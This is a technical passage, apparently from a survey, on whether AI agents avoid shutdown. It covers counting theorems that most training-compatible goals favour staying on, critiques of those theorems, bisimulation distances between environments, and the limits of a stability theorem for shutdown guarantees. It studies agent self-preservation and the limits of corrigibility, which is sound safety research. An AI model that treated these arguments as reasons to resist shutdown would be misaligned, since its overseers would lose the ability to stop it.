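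In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, the agent is in an unvisited state where one action leads to shutdown, which is also unvisited. If another action leads to a recurrent state where the agent can stay forever, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards for staying there add up to ten times the reward for a single step. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, on entry, whereas in the WORK and OFF example the agent collects it at every step.

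If a goal gives a reward of 5 for shutdown and 0.3 for each step in the recurrent state, shutting down is worth 5 and staying on is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent shuts down. With the two rewards swapped, shutting down is worth 0.3 and staying on is worth 5 × 10 = 50, so the agent stays on. Krakovna and Kramar treat both goals as compatible with training because they differ only in states the agent never visited.

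Swapping the two rewards turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The shutdown reward counts only once and the recurrent state's reward counts several times, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is larger. After the swap, the larger reward counts several times. However, the swap does not turn every goal that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. For example, if the recurrent state's reward counts ten times, a goal with rewards of 5 for shutdown and 0.6 for the recurrent state favours staying on by 6 to 5, and still favours it after the swap, by 50 to 0.6.

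If there are $n$ suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into $n$ goals that favour staying on, one for each swap. No goal turns up twice, because one can always tell which swap produced it: the recurrent state with the highest reward is the one that received the reward for shutdown. So if $x$ goals favour shutdown, at least $nx$ favour staying on, and the share that favour staying on is at least

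$$\frac{nx}{x + nx} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 50 per cent with one recurrent state, 80 per cent with four and 99 per cent with 99. The true share can be much higher. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, avoidance is optimal 95 per cent of the time with just one recurrent state in which the agent can stay, because shutdown would be optimal only if its reward were more than ten times as large. If the agent also collected the shutdown reward at every step, avoidance would be optimal 50 per cent of the time.

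A recurrent state is suitable only if its discounted visits add up to more than one. For example, an agent might reach a state ten steps later than it would reach shutdown, and return to it every ten steps after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits add up to only 0.54, so the state isn't suitable, but with a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to 9.5, so it is. Agents that discount the future less therefore have more suitable recurrent states.

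The result depends on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training and acts optimally for it.
- Every training-compatible goal is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one recurrent state to count.
- The agent never visited the shutdown state in training.
- From the new state, the agent cannot reach any state that it visited in training.

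The WORK and OFF example violates the third assumption, because continuing has a reward of −0.1. Developers could violate the fifth on purpose, by shutting the agent down during training. But the last assumption is the most restrictive. For example, an office assistant might receive an unfamiliar message telling it to shut down. If it ignores the message, it may go back to handling the same kind of email as in training. The reward for that work has to fit the agent's behaviour in training, so one cannot freely swap it with the reward for shutdown.

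The proof also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list. Suppose that the agent could have entered the new region during training but stuck to a task worth 20, which was optimal while the new region offered at most 5. After the swap, the region offers up to 50, so sticking to the task is no longer optimal and the new goal does not fit the training. Assuming that no training state leads to the new region rules this out. CoinRun meets this condition because the coin does not move during a level.

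### One added reward

An agent's environment may also change in a way that makes staying on more valuable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a single addition to an environment with catastrophic states can reverse the optimal choice. The addition is a valuable resource that the agent can reach only by passing through those states. The optimal policy then passes through a catastrophe with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

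The printed proof is flawed because it gives the resource half the payoff the agent would get from tampering with its own reward. An agent that could tamper would do that instead. The construction works if tampering is impossible or the resource is valuable enough.

The same idea applies to shutdown. Suppose we add a third state, VAULT, to WORK and OFF. From WORK the agent can now try to open the vault, which has a reward of −0.1, just like continuing. Once inside, it stays there and collects a reward of $b$ at every step. Opening the vault is worth

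$$-0.1 + 0.9 \times 10b = -0.1 + 9b,$$

which is more than the 0 it gets for shutting down as soon as $b$ exceeds about 0.011. The vault does not even have to open reliably. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of only 1 per cent and $b$ is 2, trying until it opens is worth 0.73, so the optimal policy is still to stay on. Any guarantee that an agent will continue to shut down must therefore limit how far the environment can change.

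This result shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often such resources occur. It also assumes that the agent values the new resource, which an agent trained without vaults might not. The paper concludes that no single reward function keeps an agent corrigible in every environment of this kind, and it proposes ranking several separate objectives instead.

### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

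Thorstad argues that the goals compatible with an agent's training are not equally likely. In Thorstad's example, someone finds an unattended albino snake. They could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person walks away. That person has never seen an albino snake but has learned about theft in general. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent might likewise infer from familiar cases that it should honour an unfamiliar request to shut down.

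This objection is especially serious if a modeller tries to satisfy the theorem's last assumption by including the office assistant's memory in the state. If the assistant remembers the message it ignored, every later state is new, and it can never return to a state from its training. But these new states are almost identical to familiar ones. It is hard to believe that the assistant's reward for answering an email is unrelated to its reward for answering the same email before the message arrived.

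The theorem assumes equal likelihood, and its guarantee weakens as training favours shutdown more. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown $k$ times as likely as each of the goals obtained from it by a swap, the guaranteed probability of avoidance falls from $n/(n+1)$ to $n/(n+k)$. With four recurrent states, it is 80 per cent when $k$ is 1, 50 per cent when $k$ is 4, and 1 per cent when $k$ is about 400. So only a strong bias towards shutdown removes the problem.

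Thorstad could answer that this still gives the number of recurrent states too much weight. If training first settles whether the agent honours requests to stop, additional recurrent states only divide the same probability of avoidance among more goals. In that case $k$ grows along with $n$, and we can't use the number of recurrent states to judge how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad concedes that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, and he agrees that including more would improve safety. He adds, correctly, that this is a separate point, which Krakovna and Kramar's theorem does not support. But the concession weakens his own argument, which relies on the agent having learned from similar cases. An agent that has never been asked to shut down has to rely on other lessons, such as following instructions and finishing tasks, and these conflict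 when it is told to stop before a task is finished.

CoinRun offers some support to both sides. The agent learned the wrong goal because its training never separated the coin from the end of the level. An agent could learn the wrong goal in the same way if stopping never interfered with its task during training. But the CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, where it had always been rewarded, rather than behaving as if its goal had been drawn at random. Thorstad also expects such mistakes to become less likely as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

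His objection applies even more strongly to Turner and colleagues' count, which leaves out training altogether. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, not what would happen if they used no judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

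Thorstad also points out that a modeller can reverse the count by redrawing the states. He replaces OFF with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in Turner and colleagues' graph, and all the rewards are different, it contains the highest reward in ten out of every fourteen arrangements of the rewards. Most goals then favour going there. If agents would choose Dreamland, shutdown avoidance is easy to prevent, but if they would see that its states are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

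The problem arises even without Dreamland. Suppose an agent can display any of 24 farewell messages as it switches off, and the modeller records which one it chose. There are now 24 shutdown states instead of one, so in the small graph shutting down leads to more states than staying on. A defender of the counting argument could reply that no sensible goal would distinguish between these messages as sharply as between working and being off, but would then also have to ask how many of the running states differ in ways that matter to the agent's goal.

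### How much the count can predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument with fewer assumptions about the environment. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Its goals are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and any set of preferences is possible, except indifference between all outcomes.

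A dead agent can only do nothing. If a living agent could get the same prospects by doing nothing, survival offers everything death does and usually more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose survival than death. The argument needs no relabelling, because the dead agent's one option is also among the living agent's options. If survival expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

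But Tarsney notes that real choices seldom have this form, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent that resists shutdown may lose its operators' trust. Predicting a choice between two such actions would require a ranking by power that works for any goal, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of this kind exists.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other three, or raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other three should rule that outcome out, because it then gets something it likes for certain, compared with a probability of 5/6 if it boosts an outcome it likes. An agent that wants only one outcome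 should boost it, because this gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. One cannot say which action an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may be of little use for predicting agents with many competitors, for whom seeking power carries risks and other drawbacks. He remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. However, he does not claim that real agents' goals will be random or nearly random.

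## Measuring the difference between two environments

The counting arguments concern an agent in a region its training never covered. Gunter and colleagues study environments that have changed only slightly, so they need a way to measure the change. The obvious way is to write out both environments as tables of rewards and transition probabilities and subtract one table from the other, entry by entry.

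Comparing transition tables entry by entry can show a large difference between two descriptions of the same environment. In the WORK and OFF example, the table for a policy that shuts down half the time has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Listing OFF first changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so all four entries differ by 0.5.

Splitting a state causes more trouble, because the two tables can no longer be subtracted. Suppose a modeller replaces WORK with two states, MORNING and AFTERNOON. In each, continuing has a reward of −0.1 and leads to the other, and shutting down leads to OFF as before. The agent has the same choices with the same rewards, but the original table has two rows and the new one has three.

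### Exact bisimulation

Computer scientists had already faced this problem when comparing programs, and they solved it by comparing states according to what can happen from them onwards. Two states of a Markov decision process are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states.

Repeated splitting finds the groups, even though their definition sounds circular. One starts with all the states in a single group and splits it wherever the rewards differ. One then splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until no group splits. In the example, the first step separates OFF from MORNING and AFTERNOON, because continuing has a different reward in OFF. MORNING and AFTERNOON stay together because both lead to the working group under "continue" and to OFF under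 "shut down". Merging the two gives back the original WORK.

In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) point out that bisimulation is too strict for practical use. If continuing reduced the reward by 0.1001 in the afternoon and 0.1 in the morning, the two states would no longer be bisimilar and would count as no more alike than MORNING and OFF. Since the numbers in a model usually come from experiments or estimates, almost no two states would match.

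### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the test with a distance, which is 0 for bisimilar states and grows gradually as they become less alike. The distance between two states $s$ and $s'$ is

$$d(s,s') = \max_{a}\Big\{\, c_R\,\big|R(s,a)-R(s',a)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(s,a),P(s',a)\big) \Big\}.$$

For each action $a$, the first term is the difference between the immediate rewards in the two states. The second is the difference between the states that the action leads to. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ set how much each term counts, and the distance is the largest weighted total across all actions. Gunter and colleagues require that the weights add up to 1 and that $c_T$ is at least the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the usual choice is $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$.

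An action can lead to several states with different probabilities, so the second term has to compare two probability distributions. It uses the earth mover's distance $W_d$, also called the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance. If we picture the first distribution as piles of earth, one at each state, and the second as holes to fill, the work of moving earth from one state to another is the amount moved times the distance $d$ between the states. $W_d$ is the least total work needed to fill every hole.

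Suppose an action leads to MORNING with probability 0.9 and to OFF with probability 0.1 from one state, but to AFTERNOON with probability 0.6 and to OFF with probability 0.4 from another. The distance between MORNING and AFTERNOON is 0, and each is 0.1 from OFF, as the next calculation will show. To minimize the total of probability times distance, we move 0.6 from MORNING to AFTERNOON, which adds 0, and the remaining 0.3 from MORNING to OFF, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The 0.1 already in OFF stays there. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.03. If we compared the distributions entry by entry, we would count 90 per cent of the probability as moved, because we would be treating MORNING and AFTERNOON as unrelated.

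The distance $d$ appears on both sides of its own definition, but Ferns and colleagues prove that some $d$ satisfies it, using a method that also computes it. The method starts with every distance at 0, puts these into the right-hand side to get new distances, and repeats the substitution. For WORK and OFF, the "continue" action gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the first round, 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 in the second, and 0.0271 in the third. The distances never fall and cannot exceed the largest difference between two rewards, so they converge, in this case to 0.1. This solution is the only one. If the largest difference between two solutions were $x$, putting both into the right-hand side would show that $x$ is at most $0.9x$, so $x$ must be 0.

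### Two environments

*Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2016) uses the same formula to compare a state in one environment with a state in another. The rewards and probabilities for $s$ come from the first environment, and those for $s'$ come from the second. The states of the two environments need not correspond, but each action in one environment must have a counterpart in the other.

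Suppose the cost of continuing falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The two OFF states are 0 apart, since every action in both gives a reward of 0 and leads back to OFF. For the two WORK states, "shut down" contributes nothing, because it gives the same reward and leads to OFF in both. "Continue" gives rewards that differ by 0.02 and leads back to the same pair of WORK states, so their distance $d$ satisfies

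$$d = 0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9\,d, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = \frac{0.002}{0.1} = 0.02.$$

The same method gives the distances between WORK in one environment and OFF in the other:

| | New WORK | New OFF |
|---|---|---|
| **Old WORK** | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| **Old OFF** | 0.08 | 0 |

A theorem about whole environments needs a single number for the distance between them. Song and colleagues propose the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state in either environment to its nearest state in the other. They note that averaging the whole table would put even two identical environments some distance apart. Both WORK states are 0.02 from their nearest state and both OFF states are 0 from theirs, so the Hausdorff distance between the environments is 0.02. Splitting WORK into MORNING and AFTERNOON, or listing the states in a different order, produces an environment at distance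 0 from the original.

Gunter and colleagues prove that this distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so after two successive changes of 0.02, the environment is at most 0.04 from where it started. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same properties for distances between individual states. They also prove that if two environments have the same states and actions, small differences between their table entries guarantee a small distance. However, comparing entries cannot show that two environments are far apart.

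The Hausdorff distance is set by the state with the poorest match, so one odd state can dominate it. Song and colleagues compare a two-by-two maze, with the start in the top left and the goal in the bottom right, to a second maze with an obstacle in the top right. The Hausdorff distance between them is 20, the largest possible here, entirely because the top right square of the first maze has no close match in the second. Applying the earth mover's distance to the whole environments, with equal weight on every state, gives 8.75.

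In tests on larger mazes, the second measure predicted how much an agent gained from experience in another maze, but the Hausdorff distance did not. *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises a different measure of state similarity in both ways and reports that neither summary correlated with such gains. These studies were about learning faster, whereas a safety guarantee has to hold from every state. An average over a thousand states could hide one in which the agent no longer shuts down, so the worst case is the better choice here.

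### Why nearby states have similar optimal values

The main reason to use this distance is that it limits how much the optimal value can differ:

$$c_R\,\big|V_1^{*}(s_1) - V_2^{*}(s_2)\big| \;\le\; d(s_1,s_2).$$

Ferns and colleagues prove this inequality for states of one environment, and Tao and colleagues for states of two. The proof is by induction on the length of the run. Suppose the inequality holds for runs of $n$ steps, and let the agent take the same action in both states and then have $n$ steps left. The first term of the distance accounts for the difference in immediate rewards. The second term accounts for the difference in later value, because the optimal transport plan pairs up the possible next states, and the values in each pair are close by assumption. The inequality therefore holds for each action over $n+1$ steps. Since it holds for every action, it also holds when the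 agent takes the best action in each state.

With a distance of 0.02 and a reward weight of 0.1, the optimal values of the two WORK states can differ by at most 0.2. Both are 0, because shutting down immediately is best in either environment. The value of continuing forever changes by exactly 0.2, from −1 to −0.8.

Two environments can have similar optimal values but very different optimal behaviour. If the reward for continuing changes from −0.001 to 0.001, the WORK states of the two environments are only 0.002 apart and their optimal values are 0 and 0.01, but the best policy changes from shutting down immediately to never shutting down.

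Tao and colleagues give a bound on how much an agent loses by keeping its old policy in the new environment, but it is very loose. For an optimal policy, it allows a loss of up to 4 when the cost of continuing falls to 0.08, although no policy in either environment can lose more than 1. On random environments with 20 states and five actions, the true loss stayed below the bound in every trial. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), a longer version of the same work, reports that the loss also stayed below a bound $1-\gamma$ times as large, which would be 0.4 in our example, but does not prove that this always holds.

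### What the distance misses and exaggerates

The formula compares actions by name. Suppose the two buttons in WORK swap labels, so that "continue" now shuts the agent down and "shut down" keeps it working. The original and relabeled versions of WORK are then 0.1 apart, the same distance as between WORK and OFF. Tao and colleagues instead pair each action with the one in the other environment whose effect is most similar, which reduces the distance after the swap to 0. Their version also stops counting the odd square in the two mazes as a difference. That square seemed unusual only because the agent reaches the goal from it by moving down instead of right. Both mazes take two moves, and the distance between them falls from 20 to 0.

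Which version is better depends on the agent. An agent that knows its environment and acts optimally will press the right button whatever its label, so the swap doesn't affect it. But a fixed policy that has learned to press "shut down" will keep working forever after the swap.

The formula also uses the action that differs most between the environments, even if no sensible agent would choose it. Suppose WORK has a third action that leads to OFF at a cost of 50 in one environment and 60 in the other. The distance between the environments is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, fifty times the 0.02 in the main example, although the optimal policy avoids the action in both. The 0.02 also comes from an action the optimal policy never chooses, "continue".

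Another problem is that the distance depends on the units of reward. If the rewards in the main example are in dollars, expressing them in cents changes the distance from 0.02 to 2 without changing which policy is best. A threshold such as 0.01 therefore means nothing until the modeller fixes the units. Ferns and colleagues rescale all rewards to run from 0 to 1. To compare two environments, the modeller must apply the same rescaling to both. If each were rescaled separately, the costs of 0.1 and 0.08 would both become 0, the reward for shutting down would become 1, and the distance would be 0. But on a common scale, one extreme reward shrinks every other difference. With a possible cost of 60 somewhere in the model, the original change of 0.02 would become about 0.0003.

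The most serious limitation for studying shutdown is that the distance does not depend on which states are shutdown states. Suppose the off switch breaks, so that "shut down" still has a reward of 0 but leaves the agent in WORK. The agent can never shut down, yet the new environment is only 0.09 from the original. Doubling the penalty for continuing gives a larger distance, 0.1, even though it makes shutting down more attractive. If there were no penalty for continuing, WORK and OFF would be bisimilar. Gunter and colleagues' theorem for near-optimal policies therefore also requires that the new environment's shutdown states lie well apart from all its other states.

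### The cost of computing it

Each round of the calculation solves one earth-moving problem for every action and every pair of states. For two environments with $n$ states each, the worst-case running time that Song and colleagues give grows in proportion to

$$|A|\; n^5 \log n \,\left\lceil \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln c_T} \right\rceil,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\eta$ is the accuracy required. Doubling the size of both environments multiplies the time by slightly more than 32. The last factor is the number of rounds, which is 44 for an accuracy of 0.01 with $c_T = 0.9$, and 459 with $c_T = 0.99$. (Gunter and colleagues mistakenly divide by $c_T$ instead of its logarithm, which gives a negative number of rounds.) If every action has a certain outcome, there is no earth to divide up, and the time grows only with $|A|\,n^2$ and the number of rounds.

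*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) recasts the calculation as a game played on pairs of states. One player picks the action that makes the two states look as different as possible, and the other picks the earth-moving plan that requires the least work. Methods for solving such games can then be used to compute the distance. On Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in it, the new method took 12 seconds for 25 states, compared with 333 seconds for the usual method. For 100 states, the times were 314 and 5,298 seconds. For 400 states, the usual method exceeded its two-hour limit and the new one ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

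These environments are tiny compared with those in the earlier sections. Adding one adjustable 16-bit weight to WORK and OFF gave 131,072 states, and comparing two such environments would involve 17 billion pairs of states.

Faster approximations lose some of what makes the distance useful. Ferns and colleagues tried a version that treats every pair of states that are not bisimilar as equally far apart. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster, but it is sensitive to tiny differences, a problem the distance was meant to remove.

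Tao and colleagues estimate the distance from samples, which also helps when nobody knows the true probabilities. By their formula, estimating the distance between two versions of WORK and OFF to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 60,000 trials of each action in each state. Even this is too few for a strict guarantee, because their proof allows for an error in only one probability at a time. For larger problems, their algorithm leaves out states for which it has too little data. This is risky in a study of shutdown, because requests to stop may be among the rarest things an agent encounters.

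### Following a single policy

If the agent's policy is known, there is no need to consider actions it would not take. Tao and colleagues describe a version that replaces the maximum over actions with an average, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. When the penalty for continuing falls from 0.1 to 0.08, the WORK states are still 0.02 apart for a policy that always continues, 0.0018 apart for one that shuts down half the time, and 0 apart for one that always shuts down. The change in the policy's own value, multiplied by the reward weight, never exceeds this distance and equals it in all three cases.

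This version is even less sensitive to a broken off switch. A policy that always tries to shut down gets a reward of 0 at every step whether or not the switch works, so the distance between the two environments is 0, even though breaking the switch lowers the policy's probability of shutting down from 1 to 0. For fixed policies, Gunter and colleagues use a different distance, which ignores rewards and adds up changes in the transition probabilities and in the agent's inputs.

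## When near-optimal agents still shut down after a small change

The first of Gunter and colleagues' two stability theorems covers every agent that does nearly as well as possible, whatever its policy. It starts from an environment $M$ that is $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe, so that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best value reaches a shutdown state in at most $N$ steps on average. There is then a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, depending on $M$, such that for every environment $M'$ with the same actions and discount factor,

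$$d_H(M, M') < \delta \ \text{ and } \ S'_{\text{safe}} \text{ is } \sqrt{\delta}\text{-isolated} \;\Longrightarrow\; M' \text{ is } (N+1,\ \varepsilon/2)\text{-safe}.$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance between the environments, and $S'_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of shutdown states in $M'$. This set is $\sqrt{\delta}$-isolated if every other state of $M'$ is more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ away from it, which rules out states that look almost like shutdown but that the agent can leave. In words, a small enough change adds at most one step to the average time to shutdown, for agents that come twice as close to the best possible value.

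The agent can learn an entirely new policy in the deployment environment $M'$, as long as it ends up near-optimal there. Gunter and colleagues have in mind highly capable agents that are not omniscient, and systems that go on learning after their developers have analysed them. A good score in the test environment does not establish that an agent is near-optimal in $M'$.

### Carrying a policy across

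The proof takes a policy that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best value in $M'$ and turns it into a policy for $M$. If the new policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in $M$, it must stop within $N$ steps, because $M$ is $(N, \varepsilon)$-safe. The remaining step is to show that the two policies take almost the same time to stop.

The proof first merges all bisimilar states of $M$, such as MORNING and AFTERNOON, and then picks $\delta$ smaller than half the shortest distance between any two merged states. Each state of $M'$ lies within $\delta$ of exactly one merged state, because two merged states within $\delta$ of it would be less than $2\delta$ apart, and no two merged states are that close. WORK and OFF are the only merged states in the example and are 0.1 apart, so $\delta$ must be below 0.05.

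In each state of $M$, the agent does what it would do in the matching state of $M'$. This loses some value because matched states are similar but not identical, and the theorem allows half the margin for this loss. Suppose the cost of continuing falls from 0.1 to 0.08. A policy that falls 0.25 short of the best value in the new environment then falls 0.25 × 0.1/0.08 ≈ 0.31 short in the old one, which is within the original margin of 0.5.

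Next, the proof limits how much the transition probabilities can differ. Suppose the probability of landing in some state differs by $x$ between the two environments. Turning one distribution into the other then means moving at least $x$ of the earth between states that do not match. If such states are always more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ apart, the work exceeds $x\sqrt{\delta}$. But the environments are within $\delta$ of each other, so the work is also less than about $\delta$, and therefore

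$$x < \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta}} = \sqrt{\delta}.$$

The printed proof omits the weight $c_T$ in the distance. The limit should be $\sqrt{\delta}/c_T$, or about $1.1\sqrt{\delta}$ in our example, but the argument still holds. If the off switch starts to fail 5 per cent of the time, the new environment is 0.0045 from the old one. The square root of 0.0045 is 0.067, so the actual change of 0.05 is within the limit.

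The average time to shutdown is a sum of probabilities, each found by repeatedly multiplying the table of transition probabilities by itself. Small changes to the table's entries change this sum only slightly, and by at most one step if $\delta$ is small enough. With the unreliable switch, the longest average time to shutdown among policies within 0.25 of the best value rises only from 4.3 to 4.4 steps.

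### How small is small enough?

Gunter and colleagues never calculate $\delta$. They write that the sum moves by at most one step "for sufficiently small" $\delta$, and they assume the same when they transfer the policy. The theorem therefore establishes that some amount of change is harmless, but developers can't use it to work out how much.

In the WORK and OFF example, a policy that stops within 11 steps on average stays in WORK with a probability of at most 10/11 at each step. A policy that stops within 12 steps on average can stay with a probability of at most 11/12. The difference is 1/132, or about 0.8 of a percentage point. The proof's limit on the transition probabilities is that small only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. In general, the allowed difference is $1/(N(N+1))$, so $\delta$ shrinks roughly with the fourth power of $N$. An environment whose agents may take 1,000 steps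 would need a $\delta$ of about one in a trillion, and less if it has several working states, because their differences add up.

Gunter and colleagues warn that a "sufficiently small" change may be extremely small, possibly too small for any reasonable scheme for controlling an agent to achieve. They propose experiments to test whether agents that meet the theorem's conditions also withstand larger changes.

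The limit on $\delta$ can be much tighter in environments with many similar states. As stated, the theorem requires only the shutdown states to be separated from the others, but its proof needs a gap of more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ between all states that do not match. If the costs of continuing in MORNING and AFTERNOON differ by only 0.0001, the two states are 0.0001 apart, so $\delta$ must be below one hundred-millionth. If the costs were exactly equal, the proof would merge the two states, and they would not limit $\delta$ in this way.

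The proof has a more serious gap when the change splits a state, and Gunter and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a change of this kind. If WORK becomes MORNING and AFTERNOON, both new states match the same old one, so they can't be more than $\sqrt{\delta}$ from every state except a single partner. This gap looks repairable by comparing the probability of landing in each group of matching states instead of in each state.

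Another step is harder to fix. To show that splitting states never lengthens the time to shutdown, the proof takes a policy that acts differently in two bisimilar states and copies the action from the state with the longer expected time to shutdown to the other. The claim that the resulting policy is still near-optimal can be false. For example, an agent that always continues in the morning and always shuts down in the afternoon has values of −0.1 and 0, so it is near-optimal with a margin of 0.5. The expected time to shutdown is longer from MORNING, but copying that action to AFTERNOON produces an agent that continues forever and has a value of −1, which is outside the margin.

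The conclusion is correct here, since the limit is 11 steps with or without the split. But a pair of look-alike states gives the agent one bit of memory, and the printed proof does not rule out that such memory would let a near-optimal agent delay shutdown longer in a larger environment. Neither gap matters if the states of the two environments correspond one to one after merging.

### The guarantee in WORK and OFF

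With a cost of 0.1, WORK and OFF is (11, 0.5)-safe, so the theorem promises that after a small change every policy within 0.25 of the best value will stop within 12 steps on average. In this example, we can check directly how far the cost may fall before the promise breaks. If continuing costs $c$, a policy that continues with probability $q$ has a value of $-cq/(1-0.9q)$. This is within 0.25 of the best value if $q$ is below $0.25/(c+0.225)$, which limits the time to shutdown to

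$$\frac{1}{1-q} < \frac{c + 0.225}{c - 0.025}.$$

| Cost of continuing | Limit on the average time to shutdown, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.3 |
| 0.08 | 5.5 |
| 0.06 | 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 11 |
| 0.04 | 17.7 |
| 0.03 | 51 |
| 0.025 or less | None |

The 12-step guarantee therefore holds until the cost falls to about 0.048, less than half its original level. Below 0.025, an agent that never stops is within the margin, and once continuing earns a positive reward, never stopping is optimal.

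The theorem covers far less of this range, because of the isolation condition. In the new environment WORK is exactly $c$ away from OFF, and the environment itself has moved by $0.1 - c$. For the theorem to apply, $\delta$ must be larger than $0.1 - c$, and $c$ must be larger than $\sqrt{\delta}$. Both are possible only if

$$c > \sqrt{0.1 - c},$$

which means that $c$ must be above 0.0916. A fall of more than about 0.0084 is out of reach for every choice of $\delta$, although the agent would in fact go on shutting down in time after a fall six times as large.

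The condition also excludes changes that make shutdown more attractive. Doubling the cost moves the environment by 0.1, which requires a gap of more than 0.316 between WORK and OFF, but the gap is only 0.2. The condition can hold only if the cost increases by no more than about 0.013.

The phrase "one more step" also makes the guarantee sound tighter than it is, because the theorem compares two different sets of policies. If the margin stays at 0.5, lowering the cost from 0.1 to 0.08 raises the limit from 11 steps to 17.7. The table's limit of 5.5 steps applies to agents within half that margin of the best value, and those agents stopped within 4.3 steps before the change. Gunter and colleagues remark that choosing a smaller $\delta$ can keep almost the whole margin and add almost nothing to the time. In our example, keeping a margin of 0.49 and a limit of 11.1 steps would allow the cost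 to fall only to 0.0975.

### Changing the unit of reward

The figure of 0.0084 depends on the unit of reward. If the modeller measures reward in units of ten cents instead of dollars, every distance and the margin $\varepsilon$ become ten times as large. But the isolation condition compares a distance with the square root of a distance, and the square root grows only about threefold.

| Unit of reward | Distance from WORK to OFF | Largest fall in the cost that isolation allows |
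|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars | 0.01 | $0.001 |
| One dollar | 0.1 | $0.0084 |
| Ten cents | 1 | $0.038 |

Choosing a smaller unit lets the isolation condition allow a larger change, but meeting that condition does not show that the change is safe. If the cost is counted in cents, isolation alone would allow it to fall by 7.3 cents, to 2.7 cents. Agents within the margin could then take up to about 125 steps to stop, far more than the guaranteed limit of 12. The theorem still holds because it also requires $\delta$ to be below 1, which limits the fall to one cent here, and small enough for the rest of the proof. Nobody has worked out how small that is in general.

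Gunter and colleagues suggest choosing the relative scale of the two reward functions that brings the environments closest together. This would help if one environment's rewards were in dollars and the other's in cents, but it doesn't determine which unit to use for both.

A better repair would replace $\sqrt{\delta}$ in the step that limits the transition probabilities with the actual distance between WORK and OFF, which is about 0.1. The calculation for WORK and OFF then gives a $\delta$ of about 0.0007 instead of 0.00005, and it allows the same fall in the cost regardless of the unit.

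### Near-optimal from every state

Even with a generous $\delta$, developers could use the theorem only if they knew that their agent was near-optimal. Gunter and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that anybody will ever build a near-optimal agent for real-world goals, but they argue that near-optimality may be achievable in many constrained settings, such as chess and Diplomacy.

Chess engines may not be a good example of near-optimal agents. *Diversifying AI*, a 2023 paper on the chess program AlphaZero, calls it uncertain whether the best engines are near optimal play, because the winners of computer championships are still getting stronger every season. For positions with only a few pieces left, however, programmers have built tablebases, which are complete tables of the result under perfect play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases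 with ordinary engines, which choose strong moves but in most cases offer no absolute guarantee of the moves' quality.

In such endgames, researchers can measure directly how far a learned agent falls short of optimal play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) did this in *On the Road to Perfection* by counting the wrong moves that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the AlphaZero type, made in positions with three and four pieces. But a tablebase is already an optimal policy, so developers who have one have little need for a learned agent or for a theorem about it.

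A superhuman agent can be far from near-optimal, even in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against the program KataGo running at superhuman strength. The opponent wins by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and human experts have learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training against the attack.

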